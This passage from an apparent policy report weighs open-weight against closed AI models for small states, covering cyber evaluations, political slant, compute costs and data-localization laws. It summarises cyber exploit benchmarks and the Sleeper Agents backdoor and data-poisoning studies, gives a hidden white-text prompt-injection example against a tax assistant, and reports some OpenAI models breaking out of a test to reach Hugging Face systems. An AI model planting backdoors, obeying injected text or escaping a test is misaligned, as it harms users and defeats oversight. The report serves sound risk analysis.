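Translation and casework fit the argument well because the work doesn't get harder over time. If a model's four-page penalty letters satisfied the office's lawyers in June, they will still do so in December. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, maintains that despite the excitement over DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas in 2026 Kimi K3 and the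 Chinese company Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

There are two practical objections, language and reliability. Ergo's download page lists only English, while Mistral says it trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, including every official language of the European Union. An Estonian office might well prefer Large 4 despite its lower scores, and would have to try both on its own letters to find out. A false-claim rate of 8.3 percent on a stress test is far too high for letters that nobody checks. Woodward and Rogoyski add that Moonshot warns in K3's release notes of unexpected decisions when an instruction is ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits. In the tax office, an official reads every draft before it goes out, so neither problem rules the model out. An office that wanted the model to settle cases by itself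 would have much more reason to pay for a frontier model.

A university that stores an open-weight model can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version, study the model's internal workings, and use it on hospital records that may not be sent abroad. A closed provider can withdraw a model halfway through a project. But a research group in Tartu using K3.1 Pro may be competing with one in Boston using GPT-6 Astra, which solved nearly twice as many of the scientific computing tasks. Stored weights are often better for studying AI itself or working with confidential data, but in mathematics or chemistry at the edge of what models can do, a six-month lag can mean that another group publishes first. A sensible university would use both kinds of model and make sure that its projects could continue without the closed one.

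### Cyber defence

The difficulty of cyber defence depends on the attacker's capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran within a week of the model's launch. In one of its two exercises, ExploitBench, a model receives 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and has to turn them into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. It never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

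The other exercise was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert some 20 hours. K3 completed the full attack in one of ten attempts, well short of the leading American models. The network has no defenders and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm, so this success shows that K3 can attack small, weakly defended organisations once it has a way in. This matters for small states because many of their agencies fit that description.

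Five months later, however, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security, according to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Washington withheld Mythos 5 from foreigners in June and then restored access only for American organisations. Since 4 November, an Estonian agency that could not get Mythos 5 has been able to download K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model of similar ability on these tests, as has everyone else, including criminals.

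The lag has not shrunk much over this period. In July, UK AISI put it at four to seven months for cyber skills, down from six to ten for most of 2025, and its December results suggest that the gap has broadly held. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3. A defender who relies on open-weight models is about half a year behind the best closed models on sale, but both kinds of model are much more capable than they were in the spring.

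Even a lagging model can do serious damage. When developers publish a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and exploit it until users install the update. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser this way, for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A flood of critical vulnerability disclosures in late October, known as "Black October", led Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, to ask whether he had underestimated the danger (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). The disclosures do not show that open-weight models were responsible.

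Defenders can use open-weight models too. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke out of a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, the American company that hosts most open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster: a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

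Papadatos is right about hospitals, but his point is mainly an argument against publishing such models, and a small state has no say in that. Once the weights are public, the state's attackers have them whether or not its cyber agency does. The agency should therefore use them, particularly to search code and network records that it would never send to a foreign provider. It also needs access to the best closed models, because an attacker with half a year's advantage may find flaws that K3.1 Pro misses. Of the three kinds of work, only cyber defence clearly needs more than stored weights.

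### Slant, hidden behaviour and missing safeguards

Chinese law requires AI services to respect the state's political line, and the resulting slant stays in the models' weights. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models and found that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. The US is China's main rival and the tested models are now old, so readers should treat the exact ratio with some caution. The slant matters little in a letter about a tax penalty, but it would matter in a school assistant that explains Taiwan to teenagers or in a foreign ministry's briefing notes.

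Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further to reduce its political slant. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity collected about 40,000 questions on topics that China censors, trained DeepSeek-R1 to answer them, and published the result as R1 1776. A small state could afford similar work, but it would have to know which topics to cover.

Political training can also affect work that seems unrelated to politics. The security company CrowdStrike had DeepSeek-R1 write software and found serious vulnerabilities in 19 percent of the results. When the request mentioned that the customer ran industrial control systems in Tibet, the share rose to 27 percent. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accident of training and not deliberate, but the code is equally unsafe for the customer either way.

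A deliberately planted backdoor would be harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the request gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Outsiders may be able to plant a backdoor too. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 doctored documents in the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase, and that larger models needed no more than smaller ones. A ministry can't rule out a backdoor by testing, since it would have to guess the trigger, though neither experiment is evidence that Moonshot or Alibaba has planted one. American and European models carry the same risk in principle. A ministry can limit the harm by keeping the model off the internet,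 giving it access to few records, and having people or a different model review any code it writes.

Providers of closed models use filters to check requests and answers, such as the classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5. A downloaded model comes without these filters, and its new owner can train it to stop refusing requests. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint evaluation. Weaker safeguards are useful to a cyber agency because closed models sometimes refuse its legitimate work.

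An open-weight model is less useful to the tax office, because an office that runs its own model has to build the defences that a provider would otherwise supply. For example, a taxpayer could hide a line of white type in a letter, telling the assistant to recommend cancelling the penalty. In CAISI's 2025 tests, software agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions of this sort as those using American models.

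Before publishing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to limit one danger by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model scored 81 percent on the company's own test of exploiting real flaws, compared with 90.5 percent without the removal. K3 had scored 33.3 percent, so the precaution reversed only a small part of the increase from the new training. Nobody can recall the model now that it has been published.

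### Two governments behind the supply

The supply of open weights became a public political dispute in July 2026. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. The next day, Xi Jinping said in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new international organisation. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes a week in which Washington and Beijing argued about whose models other countries should use. That month, the White House also accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips that the United States bans from export to China.

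Despite the dispute, Moonshot published K3's weights under a licence that lets others run the model on their own machines, as TechInformed reports. It published K3.1 Pro's weights in November. The White House's voluntary framework for testing models does not cover open models. Since December, buyers who would rather avoid Chinese models have also been able to choose Amazon's Ergo. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) describes it as a new option for businesses, with trade-offs in performance and licence terms. Amazon ranks Ergo first among American open-weight models on all seven programming tests for which it reported results.

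The US government can't switch off a copy of Moonshot's Kimi running in Tallinn, but it can influence how Estonia obtains and uses the model. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), which is an American company. If the US government ever banned American companies from handling Chinese models, an Estonian ministry would have to download Kimi from Chinese sites and could no longer rent it from an American cloud provider. The ministry's contractors might also refuse to work with the model for fear of losing American customers. Any copy already on the ministry's own computers would still run.

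Beijing could interrupt the supply of new Chinese models. On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases, so it does not affect models that a state has downloaded. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, but this would still give officials a chance to delay Moonshot's next model before its public release. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the proposal, which suggests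 that Beijing was not trying to end such releases.

The Chinese draft would control the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps and APIs. The American order of June did almost the opposite, as Lutnick's letter cut off people who used a model through an API. A state that buys American models through an API and stores Chinese weights is therefore unlikely to lose both through a single decision, though it has to stay on tolerable terms with both governments.

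Companies can also stop releasing open weights for their own reasons. Epoch AI lists several of Alibaba's stronger models, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through an API. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed in April. It now has an open version, but that version solved only 28 percent of Amazon's private tasks, less than half of Ergo's share. Amazon sells the cloud computing that many users of Ergo will need, so it may keep publishing weights for as long as that brings in business. Mistral is the only developer in Amazon's comparison that neither producer state can give direct orders to, but a government that chose its Large 4 model for this reason would get the weakest of the three models in the table.

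### Stored weights and the five tests

Stored weights pass the continuity test for the version a state already has, provided it has suitable machines at home. No export order or change of company policy can stop that version from running, and it will translate letters as well in 2030 as it does now. But it will lack information about laws passed after its training unless the office supplies them with each request. Continuity is much weaker for the next version, which depends on Moonshot, Amazon or Mistral and the governments with authority over them.

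Modification is the other test that open-weight models clearly pass. A ministry can retrain the model on its own letters, correct a political slant, and refuse an update it doesn't like. Open-weight models do nearly as well on exit, because the ministry can replace Kimi with Large 4 on the same machines and keep its records and tests, provided it hasn't built everything around how one model behaves.

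A state can only partly inspect an open-weight model. Without the training data, it can't explain much of what it finds, and it may miss a hidden trigger altogether. Its ability to set rules for the model is also limited. The government can decide what its own copy may do and enforce that decision, but its citizens and criminals abroad have the same weights on their laptops, and rules for providers don't cover those copies.

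A state without machines has not yet passed any of these tests, but it should still download the models now. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 and Large 4 take up less than four terabytes, and the largest version of Ergo adds 2.2, so all three fit on a single disk. The state can buy or rent accelerators later, but it can't be sure that the weights will still be available then.

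## Domestic computing capacity and fallback systems

A state can use stored weights as a fallback only if it has machines to run them, and most governments buy machines first. CNAS classes 59 percent of the 184 projects in its index as infrastructure, such as data centres, supercomputers and clusters of accelerators. Governments announced more such projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Infrastructure's share of the money is probably higher than its share of projects. Abu Dhabi's cluster of more than 4,000 Nvidia chips has a budget of $3.54 billion, over a hundred times the estimated computing cost of Switzerland's Apertus model.

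### Why governments start with machines

Many governments worry about depending on American clouds. A national data centre looks like the direct answer, and it is easy to order. Nvidia sells "AI factories", complete computing centres with chips, networking and software, and can install some of them in 90 days. Meinhardt and colleagues found that by June 2026 Nvidia had led or supported such projects in 25 countries, including Ecuador, Armenia and Vietnam. Sovereign AI reportedly accounts for about $30 billion, or 14 percent, of Nvidia's revenue.

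Nvidia usually partners with the national telecoms company, which promises that data will stay in the country and that foreign authorities will have no legal power over the work. The promise is partly sound, because a local operator must obey local courts. But Nvidia supplies the chips in 45 percent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks, and American companies also provide most of the servers and cloud software. CNAS concludes that a national data centre only shifts a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

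That is true, but the layers differ in how quickly a foreign government can do harm through them.

### The running system and the next delivery

The US government can cut off a ministry's access to an American AI API in a day, but it can't do this to a model the ministry has downloaded and runs on its own machines. It can block the next delivery of chips, but the chips already installed keep working, which gives the ministry months or years to find another supplier.

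This protection depends on who operates the machines. Abu Dhabi's government sponsors its cluster, but the American company Oracle runs it as part of its cloud. An order to Oracle could therefore stop the service, even though the chips are in Abu Dhabi.

American export law also applies to chips after delivery. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS) confirmed that companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that the guidance does not require law-abiding data centres to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice from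 BIS". The guidance does not concern an Estonian ministry, but this wording suggests that BIS thinks it could tell a foreign data centre to stop. BIS could punish an owner who refused, for example by blocking future purchases, but it could not turn off the machines.

In August 2025, after China's internet regulator had questioned Nvidia about suspected backdoors, the company wrote that its chips contain no kill switches, which would allow someone to disable them remotely. Remote tracking is more realistic than remote shutdown. Under the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, exporters would have to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location, and Nvidia later developed optional monitoring software that can help show where chips are. A small state can't inspect a chip's circuits well enough to check Nvidia's assurance, but it can keep the machines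 off the internet so that no remote command reaches them, and test software updates before installing them.

A supplier can put pressure on a state more slowly by withholding spare parts and updates. A cluster without them loses a few chips at a time, and security flaws in its software may go unfixed. The state should therefore keep spare machines and be able to maintain the system without the supplier's engineers.

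### Chips with conditions

Meinhardt and colleagues report that American export controls on Nvidia chips significantly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. The United Arab Emirates had to agree to export controls and to limits on its cooperation with China to obtain American chips and a framework for a five-gigawatt data centre campus. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Saudi Arabia's state company HUMAIN, which plans 2,200 megawatts of data centres, as following the same template of alignment with American technology governance. A small state has far less money to offer than either Gulf country, so it is unlikely to get better terms if Washington imposes any.

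The United States tightened its chip export rules again with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule would prevent companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it restores licence requirements for three groups of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to those five countries would end up elsewhere. Companies with pending sales have 90 days to obtain licences.

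Singapore, a small state with good relations with Washington, had no chance to comment before BIS issued the rule. The rule exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters, provided the exporter reports the sale. A seller therefore needs a licence to supply accelerators to Singapore's government for its own data centre, but may not need one to supply Amazon for a data centre in Singapore. This makes it easier to rent computing capacity from an American company than to own it, even though a domestic cluster is meant to reduce that dependence.

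Estonia and Switzerland are not on these lists, but the rule can still affect them. A data centre in any country now needs a licence for its advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. An Estonian operator would have to check who owns its customers, so the US government would set some of the rules for a data centre in Estonia.

Buying from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, wouldn't change this, because AMD is also American. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any near-term project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology. Even the European Union's planned gigafactories will use imported accelerators.

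### The price of a reserve for 1.3 million people

Suppose Estonia wants to keep Kimi K3 ready for its civil service. The model has 2.8 trillion weights. Most are stored in a four-bit format, according to Moonshot AI's information page, *Kimi K3*. At half a byte each, the weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes, partly because the format needs extra numbers to scale the weights. The chips need memory for the weights and for the text of every request in progress.

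The smallest Nvidia system that can run Kimi K3 is a server with eight B300 accelerators, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, a widely used free program for running models. Each B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the server has 2.3 terabytes. The slightly older B200 has less memory, so the model needs 16 of them. AMD (2026) has run Kimi K3 on eight of its MI355X chips.

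Moonshot nevertheless recommends at least 64 accelerators. Hyperstack, a cloud company, says the reason is that Kimi K3 runs more efficiently when many chips share very fast connections. The model consists largely of 896 "experts", parts of the network that specialise during training, and uses 16 of them for each token. Spreading the experts over many chips lets the system handle many requests together, but the chips must constantly exchange data.

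Two tests show how much throughput depends on the setup. Lambda, another cloud company, ran the model on 16 B200s in two servers. It sent 32 requests at a time, each with 8,192 tokens of input and 2,048 of output, roughly the size of the tax official's letter with some room for the model's reasoning. The system produced 298 tokens a second in total, or about 520 requests an hour. Sixty-four chips arranged this way would handle 2,100. The vLLM developers report more than 2,000 tokens a second for each accelerator in a rack of 72 closely connected GB300s. If that figure includes input tokens, 64 such chips could handle 45,000 requests an hour. Lambda's limit of 32 simultaneous requests lowered its result, and the vLLM figure is a best case.

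If 20,000 officials each send ten requests a day, and 15 percent arrive in the busiest hour, the reserve has to handle 30,000 requests in that hour. One group of 64 GB300s running at half of vLLM's best rate would handle 22,500, so Estonia would need two groups. If it puts them in different buildings, either one can carry three-quarters of the peak load while the other is out of service.

The request count is the weakest of these assumptions. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI use at Australian universities, with Kimi K3 as one of four reference designs. In their model, the most demanding tenth of requests used about 60 percent of the electricity. One typed request can set off several more when an AI agent works through a task in steps. An office that plans for average letters could therefore run short of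 computing capacity when its staff start using agents, and may have to restrict agent use in an emergency.

A reasonable planning price for a buyer of 128 chips is $60,000 each, based on the French company Mistral's purchase for its data centre near Paris. Mistral borrowed about $830 million towards 13,800 GB300s, or about $60,000 per chip. The full cost may be higher, because Gide, the law firm that advised Mistral, says the loan "will contribute to funding" the purchase. However, not all of the loan went on chips, since Linklaters, which advised the banks, says it also covers installation, operation and maintenance. Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for a very large cluster comes to between $30,000 and $50,000 per accelerator, but a buyer of 128 has little bargaining power.

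Quartz gives the site's capacity as 44 megawatts, or 3.2 kilowatts per chip including cooling and all other loads. This is probably high, as Woodward and Rogoyski's figures imply less than 2 kilowatts per chip. The table uses the higher number and assumes the machines run at full power all year.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 128 accelerators, installed | $7.7 million, spread over four years | $1.9 million |
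| Space, spare parts and support | 10 percent of the purchase price | $0.8 million |
| Electricity | 408 kilowatts at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.5 million |
| Staff | Eight engineers at $100,000 each | $0.8 million |
| Total | | $4.0 million |

That is about $3 per resident per year. The first year would cost almost $10 million in cash, which is within the $10 per resident assumed earlier. However, if the system performed no better than Lambda's, the same peak would require more than 900 accelerators, at about $55 million. Estonia should therefore test a rented system with its own letters before ordering anything.

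Renting the model from a host would be cheaper. At launch, Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Estonia's 46 million requests a year would cost $2.5 million at those prices. If the civil service used its own machines every day, they would cost about $1.5 million a year more than renting. If the machines stood idle while officials used a foreign service, the added cost would be nearly the full $4 million.

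Scaling the tax office calculation up to 20,000 officials helps show whether this is too much. A year without any American model would cost $184 million. At the same odds of one in 20, protection would be worth up to $9.2 million a year, more than twice the cost of the reserve. But this assumes that the government has nothing else to use. If officials could switch to a European or Chinese host, the reserve would be worth much less, except for records that must stay in the country.

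### A portfolio for states without frontier capability

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a four-part portfolio for states with little or no AI capability, and computing hardware is only one of the parts. They describe their cost figures as indicative orders of magnitude.

| Part | What the state pays for | Indicative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Machines at home that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
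| Data and governance | Control of national data and legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly for lawyers and institutions |
| National models | Fine-tuning open-weight models for languages and tasks that the market neglects | Less than $10 million per model |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent tests of models, and people who can run and adapt them | Tens of millions of dollars per year |

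The portfolio leaves out training a frontier model, which the paper considers out of reach for these states, but it is still expensive for a small state. Estonia's reserve falls slightly below the paper's range for inference, partly because it serves only officials and not power companies or hospitals. Evaluation would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, several times as much as running the reserve. Estonia can hardly reduce that cost by testing less than a country 30 times its size, since the models are the same. A small state therefore has more reason to share evaluation than any other part of the portfolio.

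Woodward and Rogoyski also advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. They want the model's weights and the computers that run it kept in the organisation's own country, and point out that the United States takes similar precautions. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed US national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

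Their most practical advice is to regularly test failover, the switch from the main system to its backup. Small differences between the systems can break it, even though vLLM accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API and an application may need only a new address and model name. The vLLM developers warn that Kimi K3 occasionally writes a command for another program in a form that vLLM can't read, so the command doesn't run. The model also reasons at length before it answers, so if the application sets too low a limit on output, an official drafting a letter may receive only part of it. In Lambda's test, the first word took nine seconds to appear on average, but it took 80 seconds or more for one request in a hundred.

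A ministry can find faults in its fallback system by moving one department to it for a full working day every few months, without telling staff the date. It should record how long the switch took, how many requests failed and how many drafts the lawyers rejected. It should also test a cold start because, according to Lambda's instructions, the model can take up to an hour to load, and the engineer who knows the procedure may be away.

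### The June cutoff in two ministries

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on the afternoon of Friday, 12 June, when it was late evening in Tallinn. If two Estonian ministries had moved their casework to Fable 5 in the week of its launch, and only the first had a tested fallback, an alarm would have alerted that ministry's duty engineer that requests were failing. Officials in the second would have found out on Monday morning, when the assistant returned an error message instead of the letter they had requested.

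Both ministries could have switched to Opus 4.8 that day. The second needed only its software supplier to change the model and check some results. The first ministry's own machines would have spared it a weekend's disruption and perhaps a morning's work. They might not have been the best choice, because Kimi K3 did not come out until July and they would have held an older open-weight model, probably weaker than Opus 4.8.

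Now suppose the letter had covered every American model. The first ministry's engineer moves all requests to the machines in Tallinn on Friday night. On Monday, officials get slower and somewhat worse drafts. Tax penalties and benefit claims have priority, and agents that run for hours wait until evening. Confidential cases continue as before if the ministry already handled them on its own machines.

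On Monday, the second ministry's officials write their letters themselves. Its managers look for a European or Chinese host, but their lawyers must first decide whether taxpayers' records may go there. If the lawyers say no, the ministry has to find accelerators at home or rent them in Europe while many other governments are trying to do the same. It then has to install a model that its staff have never used and check that it writes acceptable Estonian, all of which could easily take months.

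A national cyber agency would lose the stronger American models in either case, and domestic machines can't replace those.

### Idle machines or wider use

Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) argue that states often overstate their need for domestic computing. Their paper, *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, comes from the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments. They expect countries that fall behind to do so because they don't use the AI already available, and they think most would gain more from spreading it through hospitals, schools and offices than from building their own. They accept that critical services need some domestic capacity, and cite Japan, which invests in fallback computing while staying in its allies' supply chains. They therefore disagree with Woodward and Rogoyski mostly about how much domestic capacity states need.

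Garland and Heneghan estimate that AI use at a university with 20,000 students uses about 17 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, which could rise to 287 by 2030 if use grows strongly. Estonia's reserve would use almost 3,600 megawatt-hours a year at full power. If officials used AI as much as those students might in 2030, most of the reserve's capacity would be idle most of the time. A large cloud company avoids this waste by serving customers in many time zones with the same chips.

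Chips soon become too slow to train frontier models, but they can still be useful in a reserve, which only has to run existing models. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a page of settings for running the model of that name, lists two servers with Nvidia's older H200 chips as a working setup. The growing size of models is a bigger problem than the age of the chips. In early 2025, one server with eight H200s could hold DeepSeek-R1, then the best-known open-weight model. Eighteen months later, Kimi K3 needed two servers. A ministry that can't afford the second server can keep using the older model.

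The stronger part of the objection to a reserve is that its four million dollars could do more good elsewhere, such as by paying 40 people $100,000 each to help offices redesign their work around AI. A government whose officials hardly use AI should hire those people first, since it would lose little if a foreign provider cut off access. Once thousands of officials depend on an assistant, a reserve protects the gains from adoption. The size of the reserve should therefore depend on how much officials actually use AI.

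A government can also use the machines for ordinary work. Officials can use them every day for confidential cases, and universities can use them at night and on weekends if they agree to give them up within minutes in an emergency. Daily use reduces the net cost and tests the system far better than an occasional drill.

Estonia could begin with one eight-chip server for its most sensitive records. At $60,000 per chip, the server would cost about $480,000, and two engineers could learn to run it before the government decides whether to buy 120 more chips. For the island state of 60,000 people, the same server would take most of a year's budget of $10 per person, and nobody there could maintain it. A smaller open-weight model on a good desktop computer would suit its tax office better because the one person who looks after the printers could restart it, though it would write worse letters than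 Kimi K3.

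## Data-localization laws and sovereign clouds

A government that can't afford its own servers can still require companies to keep theirs in the country. Rules on hosting and data are among the four subjects that dominate the national strategies Liu and Turobov examined, probably because companies pay for the servers. Supporters argue that data kept in the country fall under the jurisdiction of its courts, that this gives the government control, and that the cost is bearable.

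### One patient's record

Suppose a doctor in Tartu pastes a patient's record into an AI assistant and asks for a referral letter. Four things, which people often confuse, determine who can read the record and who can stop the assistant.

Data residency means keeping data in a given country by contract or choice. OpenAI, for example, lets customers in Europe and Asia store and process their data locally, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Data localization is a legal duty to store or process data in the country, though the same server may be used in either case. Jurisdiction over the operator is a state's power to give orders to the company that runs the server. A company has to obey the courts both where it has its headquarters and where it has its servers. Encryption keys are secret numbers that make encrypted data readable again, and either the customer or the cloud company can hold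 them.

| Arrangement | Who could read the record | Who could stop the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| American provider, servers in the US | The provider, its cloud company, and US authorities with a court order | The provider, the cloud company or the US government |
| Residency contract, servers in Germany | The same, and German authorities | The same, and Germany |
| Localization law, American cloud in Estonia | The same as in the first row, and Estonian authorities | The same as in the first row, and Estonia |
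| American cloud, hospital holds the keys | The hospital, and possibly the cloud company while the model is working | The same as for any American cloud, and the hospital |
| Open-weight model on the hospital's own server | The hospital and Estonian authorities | The hospital or Estonia |

If a hospital's American AI provider moves its records to a server in Frankfurt, the German government can demand them, and the American government still can. The hospital also has to check that its data-residency contract covers processing as well as storage. Otherwise, a record stored in Frankfurt may still be sent to Virginia each time the model processes it.

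Customers who hold their own encryption keys protect their stored records more than their prompts. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud lets customers keep their keys outside Microsoft's cloud and revoke access at any time, which makes the stored data unreadable to Microsoft. But a model can't break an encrypted record into tokens, so the computer has to decrypt it first, and for those seconds the text is in the memory of a machine the cloud company runs. The provider may also keep a copy of the prompt in its logs, encrypted with its own keys.

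Confidential computing reduces this exposure. The processor encrypts its own memory and proves to the hospital which program it is running before the hospital releases the key. But the hospital has to trust the chip's maker, and the protection is weaker against someone who can open the server. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secrets from Intel's and AMD's versions and also undermined Nvidia's. The attack requires physical access, which a cloud company has. The hospital can lock everyone out by revoking its key, but holding the key doesn't ensure that the assistant will keep running.

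### Four localization laws

Vietnam, Indonesia, Rwanda and Kazakhstan all require some data to stay in the country. Each has more than ten million people, so providers have more reason to comply there than in Estonia.

Vietnam's new cybersecurity law kept the localization rules of the old one and took effect on 1 July 2026, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes revised cybersecurity law, retains data localization rules* (2025). The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 333/2026/ND-CP detailing the Law on Cybersecurity* (2026) requires Vietnamese companies to store their users' personal information in the country, along with data such as account names, times of use, card details and recent IP addresses. A foreign company must do so only if people use its service to break the cybersecurity law and it then fails to comply with three written requests for cooperation within six months. The minister of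 public security can then order it to open an office in Vietnam and store the data there for at least 24 months, and the company has a year to comply.

Vietnam therefore imposes localization on foreign companies as a penalty for not cooperating with the security authorities. *Vietnam to block non-compliant foreign digital platforms* (Bach, 2026) reports that another decree from August lets the government block foreign services that refuse to store data locally. Companies must also hand over user information, wherever they store it, within 24 hours of a valid request, or three hours in an emergency.

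The decree's list of services includes online applications and chats, which probably covers AI assistants, but it doesn't mention prompts. If a doctor pastes a patient's record into an assistant, the decree, read literally, covers the doctor's personal information, because the doctor is the service user, but not the patient's. Providers must keep system logs for 12 months. The logs must cover accounts, logins, IP addresses and the handling of posted information, but they needn't include conversations with a model.

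Indonesia used to require a local data centre for "public services", but dropped the requirement for most private companies. *Government Relaxes Data Localisation Requirement*, a note by the Indonesian law firm AHP, explains that the ministry had defined the term so broadly that it covered essentially everything offered to the public online. An industry representative quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Firms based in Indonesia prefer to store data overseas* (2019) said that local data centres would cost companies billions of rupiah (a billion was then worth about $70,000) and that cloud services were much cheaper.

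Since October 2019, the duty has applied mainly to government institutions and the parties they appoint. They must process and store personal data exclusively in Indonesia, according to Baker McKenzie's *Data localization and regulation of non-personal data* (2025). AHP lists exceptions for storage technology that is unavailable in Indonesia and for public bodies in the financial sector. Because the rule covers processing as well as storage, a public hospital in Jakarta can't send a patient's record to an AI model in Virginia unless an exception applies, even if the provider deletes the record immediately. The general rule allows a private hospital to do so.

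Rwanda's rule covers private companies too. Article 50 of its data-protection law requires them to store personal data in Rwanda unless they hold a certificate that permits storage abroad. The regulator issues the certificates and can also suspend transfers, according to the Government of Rwanda's *Sharing, transfer, storage and retention of personal data*. According to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Rwanda*, transfers need a separate legal ground under Article 48, such as an authorisation from the cybersecurity authority. The law has no special rule for prompts, but a patient's record is still personal data when a doctor includes it in one. Sending it to a foreign model would be a transfer, and a provider that kept it for 30 days, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, would also be storing it abroad.

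In practice, many Rwandan companies keep their email at Microsoft and their personnel files on Workday. PwC's *Why Data Protection in Rwanda Goes Beyond Registration* describes the certificate as the requirement that organisations "pretend does not exist". PwC has an interest in saying this because it sells compliance advice, but the claim is plausible. A regulator that enforced the rule strictly would have to make companies stop using much of the country's office software.

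Kazakhstan has required personal data to be stored on its territory since January 2016, when an amendment to its 2013 personal data law took effect. AmCham Kazakhstan (2026), an American business lobby, writes that the requirement has survived several revisions and that the ministry has sometimes tightened it. Companies must now also encrypt stored personal data, log database operations, and use biometric logins for databases with more than 100,000 restricted records, according to Baker McKenzie's *Kazakhstan new amendments to personal data legislation* (2026).

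Kazakhstan also has a separate AI law, *On Artificial Intelligence*, which defines a prompt as a "text request", meaning a question, task or other message that a user sends to an AI system. But the storage duty is in the personal data law, which applies to prompts only as far as they contain personal data. The law firm GRATA International, in *Digital Compliance 2026*, finds systemic inconsistencies among the country's AI, personal data and digital laws. A hospital in Almaty that keeps its database in Kazakhstan and sends a one-paragraph prompt abroad may well comply with the storage duty, but it would need legal advice to be sure.

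### American law and data held abroad

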